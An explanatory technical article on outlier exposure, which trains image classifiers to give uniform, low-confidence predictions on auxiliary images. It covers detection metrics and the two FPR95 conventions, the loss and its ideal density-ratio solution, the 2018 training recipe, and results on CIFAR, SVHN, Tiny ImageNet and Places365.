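# Outlier exposure: training image classifiers to be uncertain on a large pool of real images

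## What is outlier exposure for?

Outlier exposure trains an image classifier to give low confidence to images that belong to none of its classes. The classifier learns its own labelled classes as usual, while also learning to spread its probability evenly over those classes when it sees an image from the auxiliary set, a large pool of other photographs. This low confidence is meant to carry over to kinds of image that appeared in neither collection. The method's name comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018).

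CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, automobiles and trucks. A network trained on it has ten outputs, one for each class, and no output for "none of these". Given a photograph of a house number, it still has to divide 100% of its probability among the ten labels. It could give each label 10%, but it usually gives one label much more. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the probability an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class. The average was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on blurred random noise.

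These probabilities come from a function called the softmax. The last layer of the network computes one real number for each class, the logit, and the softmax turns the $k$ logits $l_1, \dots, l_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{e^{l_1} + \dots + e^{l_k}}$$

Because of the exponential, modest differences between logits become large differences in probability. If nine of ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the tenth class gets a probability of 69%; if the tenth is 5, it gets 94%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all ten leaves them unchanged. They therefore don't show whether the evidence for the winning class was strong or just less weak than the evidence for the others.

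The largest of the $k$ probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, ranges from $1/k$, when the prediction is uniform, to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using it as a simple outlier detector that flags every image scoring at or below a chosen threshold and accepts the rest. The detector only needs this probability to be lower on outliers than on in-distribution images, meaning images from the same source and classes as the labelled training data. The probability doesn't have to be an accurate measure of confidence. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit, but a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

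A detector of this kind is a post-hoc method, meaning that it computes a score from an already trained classifier. It can only use whatever gap in confidence that classifier already has. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately widen the gap, because it never shows the classifier an outlier. Outlier exposure can keep the same scoring method but change the classifier.

There is also a theoretical reason to intervene during training. Hein and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. They proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input without limit drives the network's confidence in some class toward 100%. Pixel values have an upper bound, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, but it shows that these networks do not automatically become less confident far from the training data.

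### Measuring detection

How well a detector works depends on how far two lists of scores overlap. Suppose a detector gives these maximum softmax probabilities to 20 in-distribution images and 20 outliers (the numbers are invented):

| Maximum softmax probability | In-distribution images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
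| 0.30 | 0 | 16 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier looks more like an outlier than a random in-distribution image does, which here means that it has the lower probability. There are 400 pairs of one outlier and one in-distribution image. The 16 outliers at 0.30 are each below all 20 in-distribution images, which makes 320 correct pairs. The three at 0.80 are each below ten of them, which adds 30, and the one at 0.99 is below none. The AUROC is 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

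AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds. With outliers as the class to find, recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers. A threshold of 0.30 catches 80% of the outliers with perfect precision. Raising it to 0.80 catches 95%, but only 19 of the 29 flagged images are outliers. Averaging the precision over the steps in recall gives an AUPR of about 92%. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. With five times as many in-distribution images in the same proportions, it drops to about 85%, while the AUROC does not change. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one outlier to every five in-distribution images, and guessing on that mix gives an AUPR of only about 17%.

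FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single strict threshold, the one that gives a 95% true positive rate. Readers are more likely to misinterpret it than the other measures because researchers define it in two ways.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, then count the in-distribution images that it wrongly flags. In the example, catching 19 of the 20 outliers means flagging everything up to 0.80, which also flags ten of the 20 in-distribution images, so the FPR95 is 50%.

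Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat in-distribution images as the positive class. They set the threshold to accept 95% of these images, and the error, FPR95, is the share of outliers that are also accepted. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 in-distribution images means accepting every image that scores 0.70 or higher. This includes four of the 20 outliers, so the FPR95 is 20%.

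So the same detector on the same images gets 50% or 20%, depending on which class is treated as positive, and with different detector scores the second choice could give the higher figure. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

Many later papers use Liang and colleagues' version of FPR95. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives it as the usual one for images, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark with 655 outliers, uses it too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, uses the other version, which counts the clean inputs the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. FPR95 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they count the same error.

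By either definition, the maximum softmax probability on its own misses many outliers, even with newer networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a threshold accepting 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 77% of the outliers in a set called ImageNet-OOD for ResNet-50, a long-standing standard network, and 70% for the much more recent ConvNeXt V2-L.

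### The image sets, and near and far outliers

Experiments on outlier exposure reuse a few public image collections. A collection that supplies the classifier's own classes in one experiment may in another supply the test outliers, which are images used only to measure detection.

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and size, with 100 classes that do not overlap those of CIFAR-10, though some come close ("pickup truck" beside "truck").
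- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): 32 × 32 colour images of house numbers, with the digits 0 to 9 as classes.
- Tiny ImageNet: 200 classes of objects from the larger ImageNet collection, at 64 × 64 pixels.
- Places365: 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 categories.
- LSUN: another collection of scenes, with far fewer categories; its test set covers ten.
- Textures: images of surface patterns.
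- ImageNet-1K: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Some of these pairings make a much harder test than others, because a pickup truck looks far more like a truck than a house number does. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs the same tests on about 40 detection methods, therefore splits the test outliers into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show particular objects. The far outliers are SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

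Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far outliers by content for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes are so varied, so they sorted the outlier sets by their difficulty in earlier experiments. Near outliers are therefore harder by definition for ImageNet-1K, but not always for datasets where the split is based on content. Using the maximum softmax probability on ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.0% on near outliers and 90.7% on far ones for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, the near outliers were easier to detect, at 80.3% against 77.8%. They also note that most earlier work tested on far outliers, so older averages may be a poor guide to performance on near ones.

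### Where the idea came from

Over little more than a year, several papers developed the idea of training a classifier to be unsure about outliers. They differ mainly in where their outliers came from.

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) added a penalty that pulls the classifier's prediction on outliers toward equal probabilities for all classes, and generated the outliers artificially. They argued that the space of possible outliers is far too large to sample, so the training outliers should lie close to the classifier's own data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, 100 outlier points scattered over a wide area left the classifier confident in empty regions near its data, while 100 points placed close to the data made it unsure everywhere outside its classes. They generated such outlier images with a generative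 adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. They adjusted it to produce images at the edge of the training data.

Lee and colleagues also tried real images, with mixed results. Training an SVHN classifier to be uncertain on CIFAR-10 photographs raised its detection of LSUN scenes from 46.3% to 100%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. But when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on SVHN house numbers, detection of LSUN scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%, whereas training with generated images raised it to 39.1%. They took this as support for generated outliers, but the real images in the failed case were all digits, which is a poor test of what a broad collection of photographs could do. They also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each set of outliers, which is impossible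 when the outliers are unknown.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained on real outliers and distinguished "known unknowns", outlier classes available during training, from "unknown unknowns", which appear only afterwards. Their loss also trains the classifier to give a uniform prediction on the known unknowns. They trained a digit classifier with handwritten letters as known unknowns, then tested it on Devanagari characters, which it had never seen. With the threshold set to accept one Devanagari character in a thousand, it accepted and correctly classified 87% of the digits, while an ordinary classifier did so for none.

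The gains were smaller with photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 as known unknowns. The same measure improved from 7% to 18% when they tested the classifier on the related outliers in the other half, but worsened from 29% to 23% on the house numbers in SVHN.

Hein and colleagues instead trained for uniform predictions on random noise, which requires no collection of outliers. This lowered their CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 80.0% to 32.7%. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects, barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%.

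Hendrycks and colleagues kept the uniform target, which they credit to Lee and colleagues, but used a different source of outliers. For the small-image classifiers they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large collection of pictures from the web. For the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They argued that real and diverse images are enough, whereas earlier work had assumed that training outliers must be synthetic or carefully chosen to resemble the classifier's own data.

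They were also stricter about what the classifier could know in advance. The test outliers came from separate sources, including textures, scenes, icons and several kinds of artificial noise. They chose their settings using noise and distorted copies of in-distribution images, such as ones with shuffled patches or inverted colours, and did not retune for each set of test outliers. Under those rules, the average share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged when 95% of outliers were caught fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

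## How does the training work?

Outlier exposure adds one term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a labelled image $x$, ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss $-\ln f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100% and grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. An auxiliary image has no correct class among the $k$ on offer, so the added term uses the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $U$ to the prediction:

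$$H(U; f(x')) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln f_j(x')$$

This is the average of the $k$ losses that the image $x'$ would get if each class in turn were its label. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, point out that labeling each auxiliary image at random would have the same effect on average, but with more noise.

The full objective of Hendrycks and colleagues is

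$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\ln f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[H(U; f(x'))\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the labelled or the auxiliary images, and the number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second average against the first. Lee and colleagues wrote the added term as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Their version equals $H(U; f(x'))$ minus the constant $\ln k$, so it trains the network in the same way. Uniform targets remain typical of methods in this family, according to Wan, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *AOE*.

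### What one auxiliary image does to the network

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an auxiliary photograph 91% for "dog" and 1% for each of the other nine classes. The loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\ln 0.91 + 9 \ln 0.01\right) = 4.15$$

The lowest possible value is $\ln 10 = 2.30$, which only the uniform prediction reaches. Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine classes at 1%, because the negative logarithm grows steeply as a probability approaches zero. To get a low loss, a prediction therefore needs some probability on every class as well as a modest top probability.

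Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and the first step in finding that direction is to work out how the loss responds to each logit. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

$$H(U; p) = \ln\left(e^{l_1} + \dots + e^{l_k}\right) - \frac{1}{k}\left(l_1 + \dots + l_k\right)$$

pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.oe*, from a library of outlier-detection methods, computes the loss in this form. The derivative of the first part with respect to logit $l_j$ is the softmax probability $p_j$, and the derivative of the second part is $1/k$. So

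$$\frac{\partial H(U; p)}{\partial l_j} = p_j - \frac{1}{k}$$

In the example, the gradient is $0.91 - 0.10 = 0.81$ on the "dog" logit and $0.01 - 0.10 = -0.09$ on each of the others. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the "dog" logit and raises each of the other nine by a ninth as much. If a step subtracted these amounts from the logits, the probability of "dog" would drop from 91% to 80%, and a second step would take it to 65%. Real steps change the weights, which also affects the predictions for other images. The gradient shrinks as the prediction flattens, and it reaches zero when every class has 10%.

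The gradient for a labelled image is also the prediction minus the target, but the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A dog photograph in the auxiliary set would therefore push the same logits in the opposite direction from a labelled dog photograph, so contamination of the auxiliary set matters.

### The ideal solution

When similar images occur in both collections, the prediction they should get depends on how common they are in each. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of in-distribution images at $x$, which is roughly how often images like $x$ occur in that collection, and let $q(x)$ be the density of auxiliary images. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that an in-distribution image that looks like $x$ belongs to class $y$.

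Now imagine a network flexible enough to choose its prediction for each image separately. Labelled images pull the prediction at $x$ toward $p(y \mid x)$ with strength $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and auxiliary images pull it toward $1/k$ with strength $\lambda q(x)$. The total gradient on the logit of class $y$ is

$$p_{\text{in}}(x)\left[f_y(x) - p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda q(x)\left[f_y(x) - \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

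The loss is at its minimum where this is zero for every class, which gives

$$f_y(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, p(y \mid x) + \lambda q(x)/k}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda q(x)}$$

The ideal prediction is thus a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform prediction. If the image is unambiguous, so that one class has $p(y \mid x) = 1$, the top probability depends only on $\lambda$, $k$ and the ratio of the two densities. With ten classes it takes these values:

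| Density of auxiliary images relative to in-distribution images | Top probability, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Top probability, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no auxiliary images) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| no in-distribution images | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After ideal training with $\lambda = 0.5$, a confidence of 70% on an unambiguous image means that images like it are equally common in the two sources. A confidence of 18% means that they are 20 times as common in the auxiliary set. The classifier's confidence therefore estimates a density ratio, although the classifier wasn't trained to estimate densities.

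Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved the same result in a different notation. They write the ideal prediction as

$$f_y(x) = \pi(x)\, p(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - \pi(x)}{k}, \qquad \pi(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda q(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution when it is drawn from a mixture with $\lambda$ auxiliary images for every in-distribution image. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the mixture has two in-distribution images for every auxiliary image.

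They also tested the formula by training a network with separate outputs for $\pi(x)$ and the class probabilities, then combining the outputs as above. If the formula describes outlier exposure well, the combination should detect outliers about as well as a network trained by outlier exposure. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the combination wrongly accepted 16.4% of test outliers on average, against 15.5% for outlier exposure. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 33.2% and 35.2%. The two kinds of training are quite different, so the similar results are good support for the formula. However, the formula assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that a real network may approach this ideal arbitrarily slowly.

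The formula adds the same amount, $\lambda q(x)/k$, to the numerator of every class, so the most probable class stays the same. In the ideal case, outlier exposure therefore changes the classifier's confidence without affecting its accuracy.

### Where confidence mixes two kinds of doubt

The ideal top probability also depends on how clear the class is. If $m(x)$ is the largest of the true class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability is

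$$\frac{1}{k} + \pi(x)\left[m(x) - \frac{1}{k}\right]$$

A low top probability can mean that the image is probably an outlier, that its class is unclear, or some of both. For example, a ten-class network trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ would give a top probability of about 50% to each of two different photographs. The first shows a blurry animal that could equally be a cat or a dog, and photographs like it are 50 times as common in the labelled data as in the auxiliary set. The second would clearly be a truck if it were in-distribution, but photographs like it are 2.5 times as common in the auxiliary set as in the labelled data.

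Outlier exposure cannot distinguish an outlier from an in-distribution image that contains no information about its class. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs from country to country, while the other is the same everywhere. If half of the labelled photographs show the common side, the best possible prediction for those photographs is $1/k$ for each of the $k$ countries. If the auxiliary images are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to predict $1/k$ for them too. The two predictions are then identical, so no score based on them can separate photographs of the common side from poker chips, even though the images look nothing alike.

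### What the loss leaves open

Where neither collection has any images, both densities are zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and any prediction has the same loss. But outlier exposure is meant to work on kinds of image that were in neither collection. Its success on them must come from how the network generalises, which depends on the features it uses to tell the two collections apart and whether new outliers share those features.

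The network can learn useless features for telling the labelled images from the auxiliary ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn against shrinking the two sets with different resizing methods, because the network can then recognise the traces of resizing. The outlier term drops almost to its minimum, but the network gets no better at detecting new outliers.

A narrow auxiliary set can cause a similar failure. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN house numbers as its auxiliary set accepted only 0.03% of house numbers, compared with 48.3% for an ordinary classifier. But little of this improvement carried over to other kinds of images. The classifier still accepted 60.6% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary classifier, and it did worse on uniform random noise, accepting 92.0% compared with 75.7%.

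A good estimate of the density ratio may not transfer to other images, even when the auxiliary set is broad. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate network only to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, which contains about nine million varied photographs. At the same kind of threshold, this network accepted none of the OpenImages test photographs but 83.8% of the CIFAR-100 images. The classifier trained by outlier exposure on OpenImages accepted 54.1% of the CIFAR-100 images. That classifier also had to learn the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and it could give an uncertain prediction for an image just because the image matched none of them well.

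In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection on most sets of new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because they are so unlike natural photographs.

The training also does not remove the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Outlier exposure changes the weights but not the architecture, so the theorem still applies far from all the data. Meinke and Hein avoided the problem by building the ideal formula into the classifier. They estimated the two densities with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves, and computed the final probabilities from these densities and an ordinary network's output. If the curves for the auxiliary images are wider than those for the labelled images, $q(x)$ outweighs $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ far from the data, and the prediction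 provably approaches $1/k$.

### The 2018 recipe

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues used a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image network with wider layers, in this case twice the usual width. They first trained it on the labelled images alone for 100 epochs (passes over the labelled data). Then they fine-tuned the whole network for ten more epochs with both terms of the loss and $\lambda = 0.5$. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, started at 0.1 in the first stage and 0.001 in the second, and declined gradually in both.

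Each step of the second stage works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a batch of auxiliary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who followed this recipe, used 128 and 256.
2. Run both batches through the network.
3. Average the ordinary cross-entropy over the labelled batch and the cross-entropy to uniform over the auxiliary batch, then add half of the second average to the first.
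4. Compute the gradient of this sum and update all the weights.

An epoch ends when the labelled images run out, however many auxiliary images remain. At these batch sizes, ten epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 3,900 steps and use about a million auxiliary images. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' statement that their experiments often used only around 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images.

They chose $\lambda$ early on, using the noise and distorted copies mentioned earlier, along with images made by averaging the pixels of two in-distribution images. These images are only a rough stand-in for photographs of unfamiliar objects. They also required $\lambda$ to have a negligible effect on classification accuracy.

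The exact value of $\lambda$ matters more for some classifiers than for others. Bitterwolf and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 2, with OpenImages as the auxiliary set, and measured the share of test outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average share stayed between 14.3% and 16.2%, with no clear trend. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, it fell from 52.4% at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 36.4% at 0.5 and 33.3% at 2. Most of that improvement came from outlier images of house numbers and noise, while the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted stayed between 82% and 85%. In the ideal solution, changing $\lambda$ would not alter the ranking of unambiguous images, so the large effect on CIFAR-100 must come from what a real network learns in limited training.

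The balance between the two terms also depends on how the code averages them. pytorch-ood's *Outlier Exposure*, a worked example for CIFAR-10, uses a cleaned set of 300,000 auxiliary images that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich prepared from 80 Million Tiny Images. It shuffles them together with the 50,000 labelled images and averages the loss over each mixed batch. About six images in seven are auxiliary, so the example's auxiliary weight of 0.5 has the same effect as $\lambda = 3$ in the objective above. The AUROC on Textures rose from 94.4% after the first epoch to 98.7% after the tenth, with small fluctuations in between.

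Much of the training procedure is still in use. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also fine-tunes a 40-layer Wide ResNet after 100 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods for plant disease images, starts from a trained classifier, greatly reduces the learning rate, and repeats the auxiliary images as needed to last through an epoch of labelled images.

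### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

A network can also train with both terms from the beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10, with detection error measured as the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers:

| Training | Classification error | Detection error (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 5.16% | 34.94% |
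| Fine-tuning with outlier exposure | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| Outlier exposure from scratch | 4.26% | 6.15% |

Fine-tuning achieves nearly 90% of the reduction in detection error that training from scratch does, and it takes much less computation for anyone who already has a classifier. With two auxiliary images for each labelled one, ten epochs of fine-tuning process 1.5 million images, compared with 15 million for 100 epochs from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues said they fine-tuned in most experiments to save training time, and sometimes memory.

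Training from scratch also lowered the classification error by almost a percentage point, but this benefit is less certain than the improvement in detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained from scratch with OpenImages and stronger image augmentation (random alterations of the training images), outlier exposure barely changed the error. On CIFAR-10, the error was 4.9% with outlier exposure and 4.8% without it, and on CIFAR-100 it was 22.8% either way.

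*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, however, reports that training with outlier exposure made another standard network, ResNet-18, significantly less accurate on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell by over 10% on images of the known classes whose appearance had changed. The ideal solution doesn't change which class the network chooses, but a real network uses the same internal features for both terms of the loss. Learning to be unsure about auxiliary images can therefore improve or damage the features it needs for classification.

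### Choosing a score after training

Detecting outliers with the trained network requires a score that ranks images by how likely they are to be outliers. The maximum softmax probability works, but it ignores how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the cross-entropy to uniform, $H(U; f(x))$, works better. Training minimised this quantity on the auxiliary images, so a low value indicates a likely outlier.

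The two photographs from earlier show why it can help. Their ideal predictions are:

| Photograph | Top probability | Other classes | $H(U; f(x))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry cat or dog, common in the labelled data | 49.6% | one at 49.6%, eight at 0.1% | 5.67 |
| Truck-like, more common in the auxiliary set | 50.0% | nine at 5.6% | 2.67 |

The blurry animal looks slightly more like an outlier than the truck when scored by maximum softmax probability. Under cross-entropy to uniform, the truck looks much more like an outlier, because the network gives almost no probability to eight of the classes for the animal, while no class gets such a low probability for the truck. In the ideal solution, a class that is impossible for an in-distribution image still gets a probability of $(1 - \pi(x))/k$. These small probabilities carry information about the density ratio even when the top class is unclear.

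Changing the score requires no further training. On networks that they had already fine-tuned with outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues measured these shares of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers:

| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.50% | 9.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.50% | 33.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.99% | 7.45% |
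| Places365 | 28.21% | 19.58% |

The new score helps a little with ten classes and more with 100 or more, where the top probability leaves out more of the prediction. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, the AUROC on random Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, one of the largest improvements. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose only from 87.9% to 88.5%, so the new score helped mainly at the strict threshold there.

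## How much does detection improve on outliers the classifier never saw?

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the first large test, measuring five image classifiers before and after fine-tuning with outlier exposure. They tested each classifier on eight or nine sets of outliers, with one outlier for every five in-distribution images, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the mean FPR95, which here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The last two columns exclude three sets of computer-generated images that were among the test outliers for every classifier.

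| Classifier | All test sets, before | All test sets, after | Without generated images, before | Without generated images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 40.3% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 65.3% | 3.5% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 67.3% | 40.5% |

All five classifiers improved on average, but some remained poor detectors. Suppose a detector has to catch 1,900 of 2,000 outliers mixed in with 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At the average rates in the table, the ordinary classifier also wrongly flags about 3,490 test images, and the fine-tuned one about 950. The share of flagged images that are outliers rises from about one third to two thirds. For CIFAR-100, false alarms drop from about 6,270 to 3,850, so two thirds of the flagged images are still not outliers.

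Outlier exposure also improved detection with an All Convolutional Network, a simpler architecture than the Wide ResNet. The mean FPR95 fell from 28.4% to 14.0% for CIFAR-10, from 57.5% to 43.3% for CIFAR-100 and from 75.5% to 25.0% for Tiny ImageNet. Detection also improved with a score other than the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and colleagues added an output that estimates the network's confidence, and trained that output to be low on auxiliary images. The FPR95 of this detector fell from 38.7% to 20.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 42.0% for CIFAR-100.

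### How noise affects the averages

Two of the three generated sets are random noise, and the third contains blobs, amorphous shapes with sharp edges. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 below 1% on all three. On the five sets of real images, its FPR95 ranged from 4.8% for SVHN to 28.0% for CIFAR-100.

For the CIFAR-100 classifier, three of the eight test sets consist of generated images, and these three account for 57% of the total reduction in FPR95. Their mean FPR95 fell from 50.4% to 13.8%, while the mean for the five sets of real images fell from 70.0% to 53.3%. Generated images also account for slightly more than half of the reduction for the Places365 classifier.

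Tiny ImageNet shows the opposite pattern. The fine-tuned classifier had an FPR95 of 0.4% on house numbers and on both sets of scenes, but 45.4% on Gaussian noise and 49.0% on noise made of two extreme pixel values. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC on Gaussian noise was only 33.7%, so it was usually more confident about noise than about a photograph of one of its own classes. Fine-tuning raised that AUROC to 76.5%.

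Noise is therefore not always easy to detect. The averages over real images are still the better guide to how much detection improves, because noise is a poor substitute for the unfamiliar objects and scenes that a deployed classifier is likely to meet. The test noise is also close to the noise that Hendrycks and colleagues used to choose their settings.

### Gains and failures on near outliers

Four of the classifiers also faced a set of outliers very similar to their own training images:

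| Classifier | Near outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% | 67.3% | 11.6% |
| Places365 | 69 other scene categories | 61.5% | 63.1% | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Two classifiers improved considerably, and two hardly improved. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUPR on CIFAR-10 images fell slightly, from 34.3% to 32.6%. The Places365 classifier still flagged almost nine in ten of its own images when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar scenes.

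The density ratio in the ideal solution may explain why the last two rows of the table differ so much. Both classifiers used the 22,000-class version of ImageNet as their auxiliary set. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the ImageNet-1K images from it, but it still has many images like those in the 800 other ImageNet classes, because they come from the same parent collection. An unfamiliar type of scene, however, probably looks more like the labelled scenes in Places365 than like a typical ImageNet photograph of an object, so the outlier term does little to lower the classifier's confidence on it.

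This does not explain the two CIFAR results, because both classifiers used 80 Million Tiny Images. The number and range of known classes may matter. CIFAR-100 already covers many kinds of animals and vehicles, so a CIFAR-10 truck closely matches its "pickup truck" class. A classifier with only ten classes has fewer such matches for CIFAR-100 images and can more easily learn that an unfamiliar animal or object belongs to none of its classes.

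### From photographs to icons and letters

The SVHN classifier provides the strongest early evidence that outlier exposure can transfer to very different outliers. It trained on labelled images of house numbers and auxiliary images of natural scenes and objects, all of the latter small. Its test outliers included Icons-50, a set of icons and emojis, and Chars74K, a set of photographed characters. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the number icons from Icons-50, and digits and lookalike letters such as "O" and "l" from Chars74K.

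Fine-tuning reduced the FPR95 from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and from 6.4% to 0.1% on characters. The absolute gains are small because the ordinary classifier was already good at this task, but fine-tuning removed more than 97% of the false alarms. The result for characters is especially informative because a photographed letter looks far more like a house number than like a landscape, yet training on natural images made the classifier less sure about letters. A huge collection scraped from the web may contain a few icons and signs, but they are unlikely to explain a result this strong.

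House numbers are also a narrow class of image, so the features that separate them from everything else may be easy to learn. Such strong transfer is not typical. On CIFAR-100, with the same auxiliary collection, the FPR95 was still 42.9% on house numbers and 54.4% on textures.

### Later results on CIFAR

Researchers still use plain outlier exposure as a comparison for new methods, although recent papers sometimes copy its figures from older ones. Wan and colleagues compared it with their method AOE, which replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction. The auxiliary set was Tiny ImageNet-597, whose categories do not overlap those of CIFAR or the test outliers. Their FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. These are the results for ResNet-18:

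| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 31.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| T2FNorm | 26.5% | 12.8% | 58.5% | 51.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| AOE | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% |

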